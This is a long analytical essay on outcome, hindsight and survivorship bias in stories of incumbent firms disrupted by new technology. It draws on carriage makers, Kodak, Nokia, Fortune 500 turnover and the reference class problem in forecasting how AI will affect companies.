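Outcome bias is a related mistake, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. When told that the operation succeeded, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When told that the man died, they rated the same decision −0.05 on average. Across all the experiment's matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points.

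Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could try to be consistent between the two. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most said that a judge should take the outcome into account, so their ratings didn't contradict their beliefs. But the 44 who said it should not count also rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96. Dolan (2024) reports the same tendency among experienced pilots judging decisions in flight scenarios (*Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*).

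Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision maker knew. If we know only that a space shuttle has exploded, we can reasonably suspect that someone made a bad decision. Similarly, someone who knows only that Kodak went bankrupt can sensibly start by guessing that it was mismanaged. That guess loses most of its value once the person can read what Kodak's managers expected and why.

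Johnson's example is Winnebago, a maker of motor homes whose shares rose from $3 to $44 in 1970. In 1972 it decided to enlarge its big central factory, in keeping with the strategy that had made it successful. Gasoline prices rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and Winnebago's results were dismal. Johnson argues that the strategy may have been the best one available unless the company could reasonably have predicted the embargo. Motor homes use a lot of fuel, so perhaps Winnebago should have prepared for higher prices, but it is hard to know whether that would have seemed a serious objection in 1972.

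A firm's results can also change how people describe the firm. Phil Rosenzweig, a management professor, calls this the halo effect in his 2007 book of that name. Observers describe a highly profitable company's culture as strong and its leader as bold, then call the same culture rigid and the same leader arrogant when profits fall. Jerker Denrell, a professor who studies how organizations learn, told Krakovsky (2004) that people take a good outcome as a sign of "visionary management" and a bad one as a sign of "reckless behavior".

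The halo effect is a serious problem for research on why firms fail, because much of the data consists of descriptions by managers and the business press. Whether they call a firm complacent may depend partly on whether it failed. If so, a researcher who relies on them will find a link between complacency and failure even if complacency didn't cause the failures. Companies' accounts of themselves also vary with their results. Johnson cites Bowman's 1976 study of annual reports, in which less successful companies complained more about the weather and other outside forces, while successful ones credited themselves.

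Louie and colleagues use the energy company Enron to show how quickly opinions can turn. Enron had repeatedly been voted America's most innovative company, but after it announced a $1.2 billion downward adjustment in 2001, the public began to despise its management practices. Enron is an imperfect example because its accounts had been misleading and its collapse revealed facts about its managers. Nokia is a better example, since it was a showcase for strategic agility while it was winning and researchers later blamed the same agility for its decline. They may be right, but their explanation is easy to accept once we know that Nokia declined.

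### Asking what was knowable at the time

The remedy is to judge a decision by the information managers had at the time. Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't work, as the MBA students showed. Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed the research and concluded that considering other possible causes of an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. For Kodak, this could mean writing the story people would tell if film had stayed popular until 2020. In that story, Kodak wasted a third of its research budget on a fad. Some analysts were already complaining about its digital spending in the 1990s.

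Forecasts from the time are the most direct evidence, provided they include the wrong ones. Kodak's 1978 forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s looks brilliant now, but its managers also had reasons to expect copiers and drugs to do very well. Early predictions that technology would close video stores were eventually right, but they were made years too soon. A researcher who searches a company's files for a memo that turned out to be right will nearly always find one, so it is more useful to compare that memo with the others the manager had that month.

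Share prices reflect what investors expected when they had money at risk. Investors valued Nokia very highly in October 2007, months after the iPhone went on sale. They could buy the iPhone, take it apart and read the reviews, and they still did not expect Nokia's phone business to collapse within a few years. This is strong evidence that the collapse wasn't obvious to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about what Nokia's managers could foresee, because they could have known things about their software that investors did not.

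Internal documents can fill that gap, and sometimes they make managers look worse. Nokia's leaders had been warned, since the company's own market review listed the lack of touch screens as its biggest weakness. But they can reasonably claim that they couldn't tell from this which operating system to back.

Hindsight also makes it easy to forget the cost of acting on a warning. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people learn overly specific lessons from disasters because they see only the cost of preventing the one that happened. To respond to the real threats, a company in 1975 would have needed a policy of responding to every threat that looked as serious as the real ones, and paying for the false alarms, because it could not have known which were which.

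### The firms that nobody tells stories about

Even if historians recovered everything Kodak's managers knew and judged them fairly, we would still have only one case, chosen because it was a famous failure. Researchers use the term "selection on the outcome" for choosing cases because they failed or because they succeeded. Survivorship bias is the form in which only the firms that lasted are available to study.

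The best-known argument about this is Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other organizations, but many of those have already failed, so managers can watch only the survivors. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors. Denrell showed that managers can form false beliefs about good management as a result, even if every observation is accurate.

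Risk-taking is the clearest case. Suppose there are 100 cautious firms, each earning 5% a year, and 100 bold firms, of which half earn 25% and half lose 15%. The bold firms also average 5%, so boldness has no benefit. But if the bold firms that lose money go out of business, a researcher who later studies the surviving firms will find 50 bold ones earning 25% and 100 cautious ones earning 5%. Boldness will then appear to add 20 percentage points a year.

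Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning over skeptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad project does far more damage if its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it. He tells his students that successful executives all brush their teeth, to show that a trait they share needn't be the reason they succeeded. According to Krakovsky, when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

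Disruption stories mostly feature incumbents that failed and entrants that succeeded. They pair Blockbuster with Netflix, and Nokia with Apple. Someone who hears only such stories will overestimate how dangerous a new technology is to old firms and how rewarding it is to new ones. Most of the firms that entered the disk drive industry failed too, but a writer could still fill a book with true stories about the few that lasted and the incumbents they displaced.

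Established firms often hear that they should behave more like start-ups. If they know only the start-ups that succeeded, they are comparing their own risks with those of a group that excludes the failures.

### Two hundred threatened firms

An invented example shows how selection can suggest a false lesson. Suppose a new technology threatens 200 incumbents. Of these, 120 hesitate and 80 commit to it early, and 30% of each group fail. The failures then include 36 hesitators and 24 early movers, even though hesitation made no difference to the chance of failure.

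Now suppose that journalists and consultants write only about the 36 companies that hesitated and failed. Hesitation looks fatal to their readers, who don't see the 84 companies that hesitated and survived, or the 24 that moved early and failed anyway. More stories of the same kind would only make readers more confident that hesitation is fatal.

Different failure rates could have produced the same number of failures:

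| What hesitation does | Failures among 120 hesitators | Failures among 80 early movers | Hesitators' share of all 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference | 36 (30%) | 24 (30%) | 60% |
| Raises the risk | 48 (40%) | 12 (15%) | 80% |
| Lowers the risk | 24 (20%) | 36 (45%) | 40% |

Only the second row supports the usual lesson, but in every row a writer could find at least 24 companies that hesitated and failed, far more than the handful people usually cite. So even if Kodak, Blockbuster and Nokia had all really hesitated, their failures would be almost no evidence of which row matches reality.

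A sample of failures alone could show whether hesitators fail more often than average, but only if it represented all failures fairly and we knew how common hesitation was among all threatened firms. In the second row, 80% of failed firms had hesitated, compared with 60% of all 200 firms. Dividing 80 by 60 gives 1.33, so hesitators fail at 1.33 times the average rate of 30%, which is 40%. In the first row both figures are 60%, so hesitators fail no more often than average. People who tell disruption stories almost never say what share of all threatened firms hesitated.

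Even the second row doesn't prove that hesitating caused the extra failures. Suppose that 100 of the firms are strong and 100 are weak, perhaps because of debt. Suppose also that 10% of the strong firms and 50% of the weak ones will fail whatever they do. If 90 of the weak firms hesitate but only 30 of the strong ones do, 48 hesitators and 12 early movers will fail, as in the second row, even though moving earlier would not have saved any of the hesitators. To support the lesson, a researcher would need to show that hesitators failed more often than early movers that were similar to them before the technology arrived.

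The halo effect could also distort the figures. In the first row, hesitation made no difference. But if people later remembered 12 of the 24 failed early movers as hesitators, much as they remember Kodak, the records would list 132 hesitators with 48 failures (36%) and 68 early movers with 12 failures (18%). Mislabeling 12 of the 200 companies would make hesitation appear to double the risk of failure.

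### Does it help to know that the examples are biased?

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers allow for the way business books pick their examples. People recruited online bet on which of two unnamed founders was more likely to have built a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion. One founder had graduated from college and the other had dropped out. A correct bet on a unicorn paid $1.

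Before betting, some participants saw five unicorns listed with founders who had graduated, and others saw the same five listed with founders who had dropped out. Each company had at least one founder of each kind, as Spotify does, so the researchers only had to change the names. Participants also read that there were plenty of examples of the opposite kind. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who correctly answered questions about how the researchers had picked the examples and who understood that the bet concerned companies drawn from a representative database.

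Among participants who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. Most participants were at least fairly confident, including 85% of those who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts. Many gave a reason the researchers had never mentioned. Some wrote that graduates succeed because finishing college takes persistence, and others that dropouts succeed because they are more creative.

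The participants had little other information, and people with no strong opinion may follow any hint when forced to choose between two options. An executive with 20 years in an industry might be less swayed by five examples. The experiment also used stories of success, and stories of failure could have a different effect. But it was a weak version of what readers usually encounter, because the examples had no plot or characters and participants were clearly told that the examples were one-sided. Participants also readily invented causes, and 66% of those who saw no examples still explained why the kind of founder they had chosen would do better.

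Lifchits and colleagues also describe the less familiar problem that a writer chooses which shared feature to emphasize as well as which companies to include. Any company has hundreds of features, so a small group of companies will always have some in common. Kodak, Blockbuster and Nokia were all slow in some respect, but they were also all market leaders with famous brands, and all spent heavily on new technology before they declined, so a writer could also use them to warn against investing early.

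### Can a hand-picked case still show how firms fail?

Someone who uses these stories might accept everything above and reply that the stories were never meant as statistics, and that a single case can show how something happens. Doctors have learned a great deal about diseases from individual patients, and engineers can work out why a bridge fell without studying a random sample of bridges.

Careful case studies are worth defending because they can reveal real mechanisms that other firms could check for in themselves. In the case of Seagate's cancelled disk drive, we can follow each step from the customers' answer to the executives' decision. Willy Shih's account shows how falling sales made film more expensive to produce. Neither explanation depends on how many other companies had the same problem. One case can also disprove a general claim, such as that a market leader with plenty of money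 and good engineers is safe.

But a mechanism can be real without making failure likely. Seagate missed the first market for small drives and survived. In the first row of the table, hesitation might have killed ten firms that would have survived by moving early, and saved ten others that would have ruined themselves by spending too soon. It would be true to say that hesitation killed any of the first ten, but moving early would still be bad advice for the 200 firms as a group, unless a manager could tell in advance which kind of firm theirs was.

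The defense also works only if the case contains good evidence for the mechanism. Engineers can test the steel from a fallen bridge, but the usual short version of the Blockbuster story contains no comparable evidence. It goes from a refused offer in 2000 to a bankruptcy in 2010 without explaining the cause, so readers supply their own. Lifchits's experiment showed how easily people do this.

Researchers can reasonably choose to study failures, especially rare ones, if they have something to compare them with. Medical researchers often start with people who have a disease and then look for the suspected cause in similar people who don't have it. Lifchits and colleagues note that this can be more efficient than random sampling, if researchers correct for overrepresenting the rare outcome. For each story of a firm that hesitated and failed, a researcher would look for similar firms that hesitated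 and survived. Fujifilm is a useful comparison for Kodak because it survived without winning the camera market, so losing that market can't be enough on its own to explain Kodak's bankruptcy.

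## How often do established firms survive a new technology?

To know how often established firms survive a new technology, we need a count of all the firms that faced it. Such a count seems to exist for carriage makers. In *Blind to Disruption*, published in July 2025, Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, wrote that the United States had more than 4,000 carriage and wagon makers in the early 20th century and that only one, Studebaker, moved into cars. He tells chief executives facing AI that they are deciding whether their company will be "the Studebaker—or one of the other 3,999".

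This kind of argument is better than the usual Kodak story because it covers a whole industry, including both failures and survivors. But the count of one incumbent that moved into cars is wrong, and so is the 0.025% success rate it implies. Moving into cars was also only one of several ways to survive.

### Did only one carriage maker move into cars?

The US Census Bureau's *The Carriage and Wagon Industry*, which covers 1909, reports that many carriage and wagon establishments had "turned wholly or in part to the manufacture of automobiles". The bureau then counted these factories as part of the automobile industry, so they disappeared from the carriage statistics without closing.

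The wagon maker McFarlan switched to luxury cars, according to Motoring NZ's *From horses to horsepower*. The Cleveland carriage makers Broc and Rauch & Lang both tried building cars, as the historian Thomas Kinney describes in Case Western Reserve University's *Wagon and Carriage Industry*. Blank's own essay refers at one point to "the three companies that survived", meaning Studebaker, Fisher Body and the Durant-Dort Carriage Company.

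Blank also writes that the carriage makers were gone within two decades. The Census Bureau's figures, which include makers of carriage parts, show a slower and less simple decline:

| Year | Establishments | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 6,792 | 73,812 |
| 1904 | 5,588 | 77,882 |
| 1909 | 5,492 | 69,928 |
| 1914 | 5,057 | 52,391 |
| 1919 | 2,544 | 24,682 |

The carriage industry lost about 1,200 establishments between 1899 and 1904, before Ford had introduced the Model T, while its employment and output rose. Cars can hardly explain that loss, and competition from bigger carriage factories is the likelier cause. The Amesbury Carriage Museum's *The Amesbury Vehicle* describes small workshops in one Massachusetts town that were losing their markets to large industrial makers and never recovered from the depression of the 1890s. It adds that the town's shops quickly moved into making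 car bodies after 1900. Many of the firms in Blank's 4,000 were probably in trouble already, and the car gave some of them new work.

The steep fall came after 1914. In 1909, 4,870 establishments mainly made whole carriages and wagons. By 1919 only 1,130 did, a drop of 77%, according to the Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922). Another 1,156 did only repairs. Some of those had presumably once built vehicles, and counting all of them as survivors would make the drop 53%. Three-quarters of the remaining establishments had fewer than six wage earners. Blank is right that the industry collapsed, but it took longer than he says, and the collapse doesn't mean that every firm failed.

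Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the carriage makers that became car makers. The closest figure is in the economist Steven Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), which traces the origins of all 725 firms that sold cars commercially in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Klepper found that 120 had come from another line of business. Carriage making was a common origin, but he doesn't count it separately from bicycles, engines and other businesses.

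Even if all 120 had been carriage makers, they would be only 3% of Blank's 4,000. The true share could be higher, because Klepper used a list of firms that sold to the general public. The sociologist Glenn Carroll and his colleagues, who tried to include every small producer, found 2,149 American car makers and more than 3,000 attempts that never reached production. Carroll defends counting the small producers in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (1996). A rule that excluded firms making fewer than ten cars a year would leave out Buick, Packard and Olds in their earliest days.

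By any of these counts, a carriage maker was very unlikely to become a car maker. Blank's conclusion holds in a weaker form, with perhaps dozens of exceptions instead of the one he counts. His figures don't show how the firms that made the switch fared afterward.

### How long the carriage makers lasted as car makers

Carroll, Bigelow and colleagues (1996), in *The fates of de novo and de alio producers*, compared start-ups with firms that had arrived from other industries, using data on American car makers from 1885 to 1981. The firms from other industries had lower death rates, especially at first. Carroll and his colleagues had expected engine makers to do best, since a car needs an engine, and had no good explanation for why former bicycle and carriage makers lasted longer.

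Klepper's results point the same way. He estimated the rate at which each kind of firm still making cars stopped doing so in a given year, adjusting for when and where the firms started. This exit rate was about 34% lower for firms from other trades than for start-ups whose founders had no relevant experience. For firms that had made carriages, bicycles or engines, it was about 56% lower.

If, for example, 20% of the inexperienced start-ups quit each year, about 9% of the firms from related trades would quit. After five years, a third of the start-ups would still be making cars, compared with nearly two-thirds of the others.

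These figures count against the idea that an old business is a handicap in a new industry, but they don't show that the other carriage makers should have entered too. The firms that entered the car business chose to, and they were probably richer and more capable than the ones that stayed out. A village wagon shop with four employees could not have expected the same results. Klepper also measured only how long a firm kept making cars, so a wagon maker that tried cars for three years, lost interest and went back to wagons counts as an exit.

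Klepper's findings give some support for moving early. He found that when firms were young, their date of entry made little difference to their exit rate. But by the age of 15, those that started before 1905 had an exit rate 76% lower than those that started after 1909. He attributes this to research and better production methods, which most helped firms that had already grown large.

Still, moving early usually didn't save a firm. The number of American car makers fell from a peak of 272 in 1909 to 9 by 1941. The Open University's *Live fast, die young* notes that most early car makers, like most makers of personal computers, lasted no more than five years. A carriage maker who acted on Blank's essay in 1905 and switched entirely to cars would probably have failed sooner than a neighbor who kept building wagons. Wagon making still employed about 52,000 people in 1914.

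### What lasted when the firm did not

Blank's three success stories describe three different kinds of survival, and only Studebaker was a carriage company that itself became a car company. It built electric cars from 1902, added gasoline cars in 1904 with an engine and chassis from outside the company, and made cars until 1966. Blank thinks it succeeded because it understood that its real strength was in "mobility". But Studebaker bought much of the skill it needed. According to Klepper, it became a leading car maker by acquiring E-M-F, a Detroit company whose cars it had been selling and whose founders included former employees of Ford and Cadillac.

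William Durant's carriage company, Durant-Dort, never made a car. Durant used the fortune he had earned from carriages to invest in Buick, and then set up General Motors in 1908. (Blank says Durant founded Buick in 1904, but according to EBSCO, the company dates from 1902 and Durant reorganized its finances in 1904.) Durant-Dort would be a failure in a list of carriage makers that became car makers, although its money and its co-founder helped to create the largest car company of the 20th century.

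In the case of Fisher Body, what lasted was a skill that two employees took with them when they left a carriage firm. Fred and Charles Fisher started the company in Detroit in 1908 to make bodies for cars. It did well, and as a result General Motors bought control of it in 1919 and the rest in 1926, ending its independence.

Skills also survived in firms that never had to change much. Cleveland had more than 80 makers of horse-drawn vehicles at the turn of the century and a couple of dozen makers of parts and related goods. The few vehicle makers that tried making cars did not last long at it, mostly because they lacked the engineering skills and equipment to work in metal. Most of the rest filled their last orders, let their workers go and sold up. But the parts makers already worked in metal, and two of them, Eberhard and Cleveland Hardware, switched to car parts. Their descendants helped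 make Cleveland a center of that industry.

Kinney has made the same point about Timken, whose roller bearings went into wagon wheels in the 1890s and then into cars. Techdirt's *Buggy Whips Not The Perfect Analogy Of Businesses Disrupted By Innovation?* replies that this confirms the usual lesson, because Timken didn't tie itself to one final product. That seems to give Timken too much credit for foresight. The company was lucky that it already made a part that works in nearly anything that turns, while whip makers had a product useful only with a horse.

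A few firms survived by staying small and building bodies for other kinds of vehicles. Swab Wagon Company, whose roots go back to 1868, is still family-owned and now builds emergency vehicles, according to Wheels That Won The West's *From Wagons to Trains, Planes, & Automobiles*.

Regions that made carriages also tended to attract car firms. Cabral, Wang and Xu (2013), in *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, studied where 771 American car firms started. Just over half had a founder with experience in a related industry such as carriages. Klepper's equivalent figure is 31%, but he counted only existing firms and people who had run one. A state with 10% more carriage workers in 1905 gained roughly 5% more new car firms a year between 1900 and 1910, after allowing for population, income and raw materials. Shipbuilding, which the writer Jane Jacobs had credited with Detroit's rise,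 made no clear difference.

The statistical evidence for the effect of carriages is fairly weak, and part of the apparent effect may come from iron and lumber, which both industries needed and grew up near. Cabral and colleagues simulated the industry to estimate how much each factor explained where car firms clustered. Related industries, mainly carriages, accounted for 41% of the explanation if the carriage makers' locations were taken as given, but only 13% if local materials had determined those locations too. Either way, towns with many carriage makers in 1900 were more likely than others to have car makers in 1910, even if few of the original firms were among them.

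"Survival" is therefore hard to use without saying whose survival is meant. A shareholder in a Flint carriage company could have done very well out of the car, and so could a metalworker or a landlord. The same history is much bleaker for someone who cares about the firm itself, as most chief executives do.

### Old strengths that keep their value

Carriage makers struggled because little of what they owned was useful for making cars. In other industries, incumbents have lost their technical lead but kept their complementary assets, as Xerox kept its sales and service force when Kodak brought out a better copier.

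The economist David Teece made the idea well known in a 1986 article. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner, a machine that uses X-rays to build a detailed picture of the inside of the body. EMI had no experience of selling and servicing complicated equipment in American hospitals. General Electric had that experience because it already sold X-ray machines. A prediction based on the technology alone would have favored EMI, but General Electric took the market from it within a few years.

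Complementary assets protect an incumbent only if customers still need them and competitors can't easily buy or copy them. In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997), Mary Tripsas showed how this worked among makers of typesetting machines. Between 1886 and 1990, the industry moved from casting type in hot metal to photographic, then digital, and finally laser typesetting. Each change made much of the established firms' engineering knowledge obsolete, and their first new machines were often worse than the entrants'.

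Leading firms such as Mergenthaler Linotype survived anyway, largely because they owned large collections of typefaces. Newspapers and printers wanted to keep using the same typefaces, and a font made for one company's machine wouldn't work on another's. An entrant could build a better machine in a few years but needed far longer to develop a comparable collection.

By contrast, Polaroid's most profitable asset, film, lost its value along with its technology. Tripsas's two studies together suggest that an incumbent can survive being bad at the new technology for a while if customers have another reason to stay.

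In the 1980s, established drug companies knew little about genetic engineering, but they knew how to run clinical trials, get approval from regulators and sell to doctors. Eli Lilly began selling human insulin in 1982 using technology from Genentech, a start-up founded six years earlier. Genentech needed Lilly's factories and sales force at least as much as Lilly needed Genentech's science.

Television is perhaps the clearest contrast to the carriage story. Klepper notes that the American television industry developed much as the car industry did, with many entrants followed by a long shakeout, but companies that had made radios dominated it. Their skills carried over, and so presumably did their brands and dealers. In a later article, *The capabilities of new firms* (2002), Klepper writes that firms diversifying into an industry typically do better than start-ups, though in some new industries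 later start-ups displace them. Cars were one of the industries where new firms had considerable success, so they are a poor choice as a typical case.

### Who introduces radical innovations?

In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), marketing researchers Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis tested the belief that big established firms rarely produce radical innovations. They traced the origins of 64 such innovations in consumer durables and office products. Each had to use substantially different technology from its predecessor and give customers substantially more benefit. A firm counted as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of product.

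Over the whole period, incumbents and outsiders introduced nearly equal numbers of innovations. Most came from outsiders before the Second World War and from incumbents after it, when large firms also became more important. Chandy and Tellis therefore doubted that the curse was general. The change may have happened because large companies had built research laboratories by then and new products had become too expensive for a lone inventor to develop.

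This is decent evidence against the claim that incumbents can't innovate, but it doesn't show how likely they are to survive. If a new product threatened 20 incumbents, and one of them introduced it and ruined the other 19, Chandy and Tellis would record a success for incumbents. Their sample also includes only innovations that reached the market, so it leaves out whatever the incumbents tried and abandoned.

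Researchers who review this literature now mostly ask which incumbents fail, rather than whether they do. J.P. Eggers and Kyung Frank Park took this approach in a 2018 review, *Incumbent Adaptation to Technological Change*. The same technology can ruin one established firm and help another, depending on factors such as what each firm already owns, what its managers believe, and how much of its old business the new product would replace. Asking which firms fail is more useful to managers, but it means the reviews don't provide a single failure rate that a speaker could quote.

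### Has half of the Fortune 500 disappeared?

People who want a single survival rate usually turn to lists of big companies. Hoffman's claim about the Fortune 500 is years old. In 2016, Pierre Nanterme, then head of the consultancy Accenture, said digital technology was the main reason just over half of the companies on the list had disappeared since 2000.

A company can drop off the Fortune 500 without going out of business. Its revenue may grow more slowly than that of the company in 501st place, or it may go private and stop publishing its accounts. Someone counting carelessly may also miss a company that has changed its name, as Philip Morris did when it became Altria in 2003.

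Mergers matter even more. Bell Atlantic and GTE, two of the largest American telephone companies, combined in 2000 to form Verizon, which kept their networks and most of their customers even though both names disappeared. When two companies on the list merge, at least one place opens for a newcomer, even if neither business has failed. Neither Hoffman's claim nor Nanterme's separates mergers from failures.

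Comparisons that start before 1995 are also distorted by a change in which companies the Fortune 500 covers. Until that year the list included only industrial companies, such as manufacturers and oil producers. *Fortune* then added service companies, including banks and retailers, so a manufacturer could lose its place to Walmart even if its own business had not changed.

The claim that corporate lifespans are collapsing is generally based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies chosen by a committee. In *Creative Destruction Whips through Corporate America* (2012), Richard Foster calculated that a company's average stay in the index had fallen from 61 years in 1958 to 18 years. Innosight, the consulting firm that Christensen co-founded, published the report and has updated it since.

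That 61-year figure can't be an average of how long companies had stayed in the index, because the index had existed with 500 members for only a year. It must be a projection from the rate of turnover. If about 8 companies leave each year, replacing all 500 would take roughly 61 years, and if 28 leave, it would take 18. The shorter lifespan therefore reflects a rise in yearly departures from about 8 to 28, and the number of departures varies with merger booms.

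The committee also changes the rules. It added a large group of financial companies in 1976, and in 2002 it removed seven foreign companies, including Unilever and Royal Dutch Petroleum. Both businesses still exist, the second as part of Shell, but they count as departures.

### How companies actually die

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) used records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. It counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales under its own name, whatever the reason. Half of any group of companies were dead after about a decade, and this was roughly true in every sector. Age made little difference, so a company that had been on the market for 40 years was about as likely to die in the next year as one that had been there for 5.

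With a half-life of ten years, only about 18% of a group of companies would remain after 25 years. If half of the Fortune 500 of 2000 are still on the list, the loss that speakers present as catastrophic is much smaller than would be expected for a typical group of public companies. The comparison is rough, because leaving the Fortune 500 and ceasing to report sales are different events.

Most of these deaths were not business failures either. Geoffrey West, who worked on the study, reports in *Scale* (2017) that of about 22,000 American public companies that had disappeared by 2009, 45% had merged or been acquired, and only about 9% had gone bankrupt or been liquidated. Many of the rest had no clearly recorded cause. The data also don't distinguish an acquisition that ends a long decline, such as DEC's, from one that is a triumph for shareholders, such as Disney's purchase of Pixar in 2006.

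James Bessen and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, measured how often the leading firms in an industry lost their position to competitors. Such losses became more common for several decades after 1970, so people in the 1990s had some reason to think business was getting more dangerous for incumbents. After 2000, they declined sharply. Bessen and his colleagues link the decline to leading firms' heavy spending on their own software, which smaller rivals found hard to match.

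Industry leaders became harder to displace during the years when digital technology was supposedly wiping out half of the Fortune 500. The same technology that ruined Blockbuster seems to have helped companies like Walmart. AI may not help large companies in the same way, since a small firm can now rent a very good model cheaply and might no longer need a large software department. But the recent trend doesn't support forecasts that assume company lifespans are collapsing.

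### The failure rate that nobody has

None of these studies estimates how much a major new technology raises an established firm's risk of failing, which is the number that a disruption story implies. Estimating this would require comparing all the firms exposed to a technology with similar firms that were not exposed, and a proper test of Christensen's theory needs the same comparison.

Normal turnover looks like disruption unless firms exposed to a new technology are compared with similar firms that weren't. Suppose 65% of the exposed firms are gone after ten years, and so are 50% of the unexposed ones. The technology may then account for 15 percentage points of the loss, but someone arguing from the example would probably quote the 65%. The carriage statistics have this problem, because the industry was already losing establishments before many people owned cars.

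Researchers have also tended to study industries that went through an upheaval, such as disk drives, cars and typesetting. Fewer historians study technologies that established firms absorbed without much trouble, such as the electronic calculator in insurance. This is a milder form of selection on the outcome, and it probably makes the danger to established firms look greater than it is.

We have rates for particular industries, and they differ widely. At most a few percent of carriage makers became car makers, about half of the incumbents in disk drives moved to the next drive size, and radio makers went on to dominate television. An average would describe none of the three industries, and an executive would still have to decide which of them a hospital or a software company facing AI most resembles.

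## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

An executive who looks to the past for guidance on AI will get very different answers depending on which past cases they treat as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to get a base rate for a new case, and every new case fits into many such groups.

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. Figures for English patients would help, but he could also be classified by age, occupation and family history, and with enough such details he would be the only member of his class.

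People usually raise this problem against those who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. On his view, there is one chance of harm given that a man is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no single chance that belongs to the man. This view doesn't settle which of those chances the man should act on.

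*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check which way of grouping them gives accurate forecasts, but a chief executive with one company has too few cases to do the same.

### One company in three classes

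A large company that sells accounting software to businesses for a monthly fee per user faces two threats from AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Its customers may need fewer accountants and so pay for fewer users, and competitors may be able to build a similar program very cheaply.

An accounting software company belongs, first, among incumbents hit by a new technology. The published rates for this class measure different things. For example, the rate for carriage makers counts those that became car makers, while the rate for disk drives counts incumbents that moved to the next drive size. Neither is the chance that an accounting software company will fail, and a speaker could pick whichever rate suits the argument.

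The company also belongs among incumbents with strong complementary assets. It holds years of its customers' records, has connections to banks and tax offices, and employs a large sales force. It resembles the typesetting firms that owned popular typefaces, or General Electric when it entered the market for CT scanners. Those firms did well, but nobody seems to have published a survival rate for such incumbents. A fair rate would be hard to calculate, because people often recognize an asset as strong only after it has protected its owner.

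If agents make accounting programs very cheap to write, the company will belong to the class of firms whose main product became nearly free. Netscape lost the browser market after Microsoft gave its own browser away. Free maps on phones destroyed much of Garmin's car navigation business, but Garmin grew again by selling sports watches and aviation equipment. Microsoft still sells Office, although OpenOffice, a free alternative, has been available for more than 20 years. There seems to be no published rate for this class either, and three easily recalled examples are not enough to estimate one.

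So the same company can look endangered, fairly safe, or likely to lose its main product whether or not it survives, depending on which past cases it is compared with. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that might be software companies that had strong complementary assets and whose product became nearly free. Suppose a careful search found three, all of which had survived. Even if half of such companies fail, all three would survive by chance one time in eight. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves too few to estimate a failure rate.

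Which class to use depends mostly on whether customers will still need the company's records and connections when an AI agent does their accounting, and that can't be determined from statistics about older firms.

### Weighting many cases by similarity

Someone who can't find the one right class can still choose cases more carefully. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new course for Israeli high schools. The members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had long experience of such projects, to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known how the earlier teams fared but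 apparently hadn't used that knowledge in his estimate.

Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo later called the team's first method the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand. The outside view starts from statistics on similar cases.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested the outside view on private-equity investment decisions. A reference class of past cases performed better than a few analogies that the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports an experiment with one private-equity group, which expected a return of about 50% on a current investment based on its own plans. The group then filled in a table of similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double what those had earned. The comparison shows that the group was unusually hopeful, but the investment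 was still under way, so the forecast might have turned out to be right.

In their second test, Lovallo and his colleagues forecast how much money films would make using similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to the past cases that look most like the new one. Suppose three earlier films took $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, and people rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 4 and 2. The plain average is $50 million. Multiplying each film's takings by its rating, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the ratings gives $70 million.

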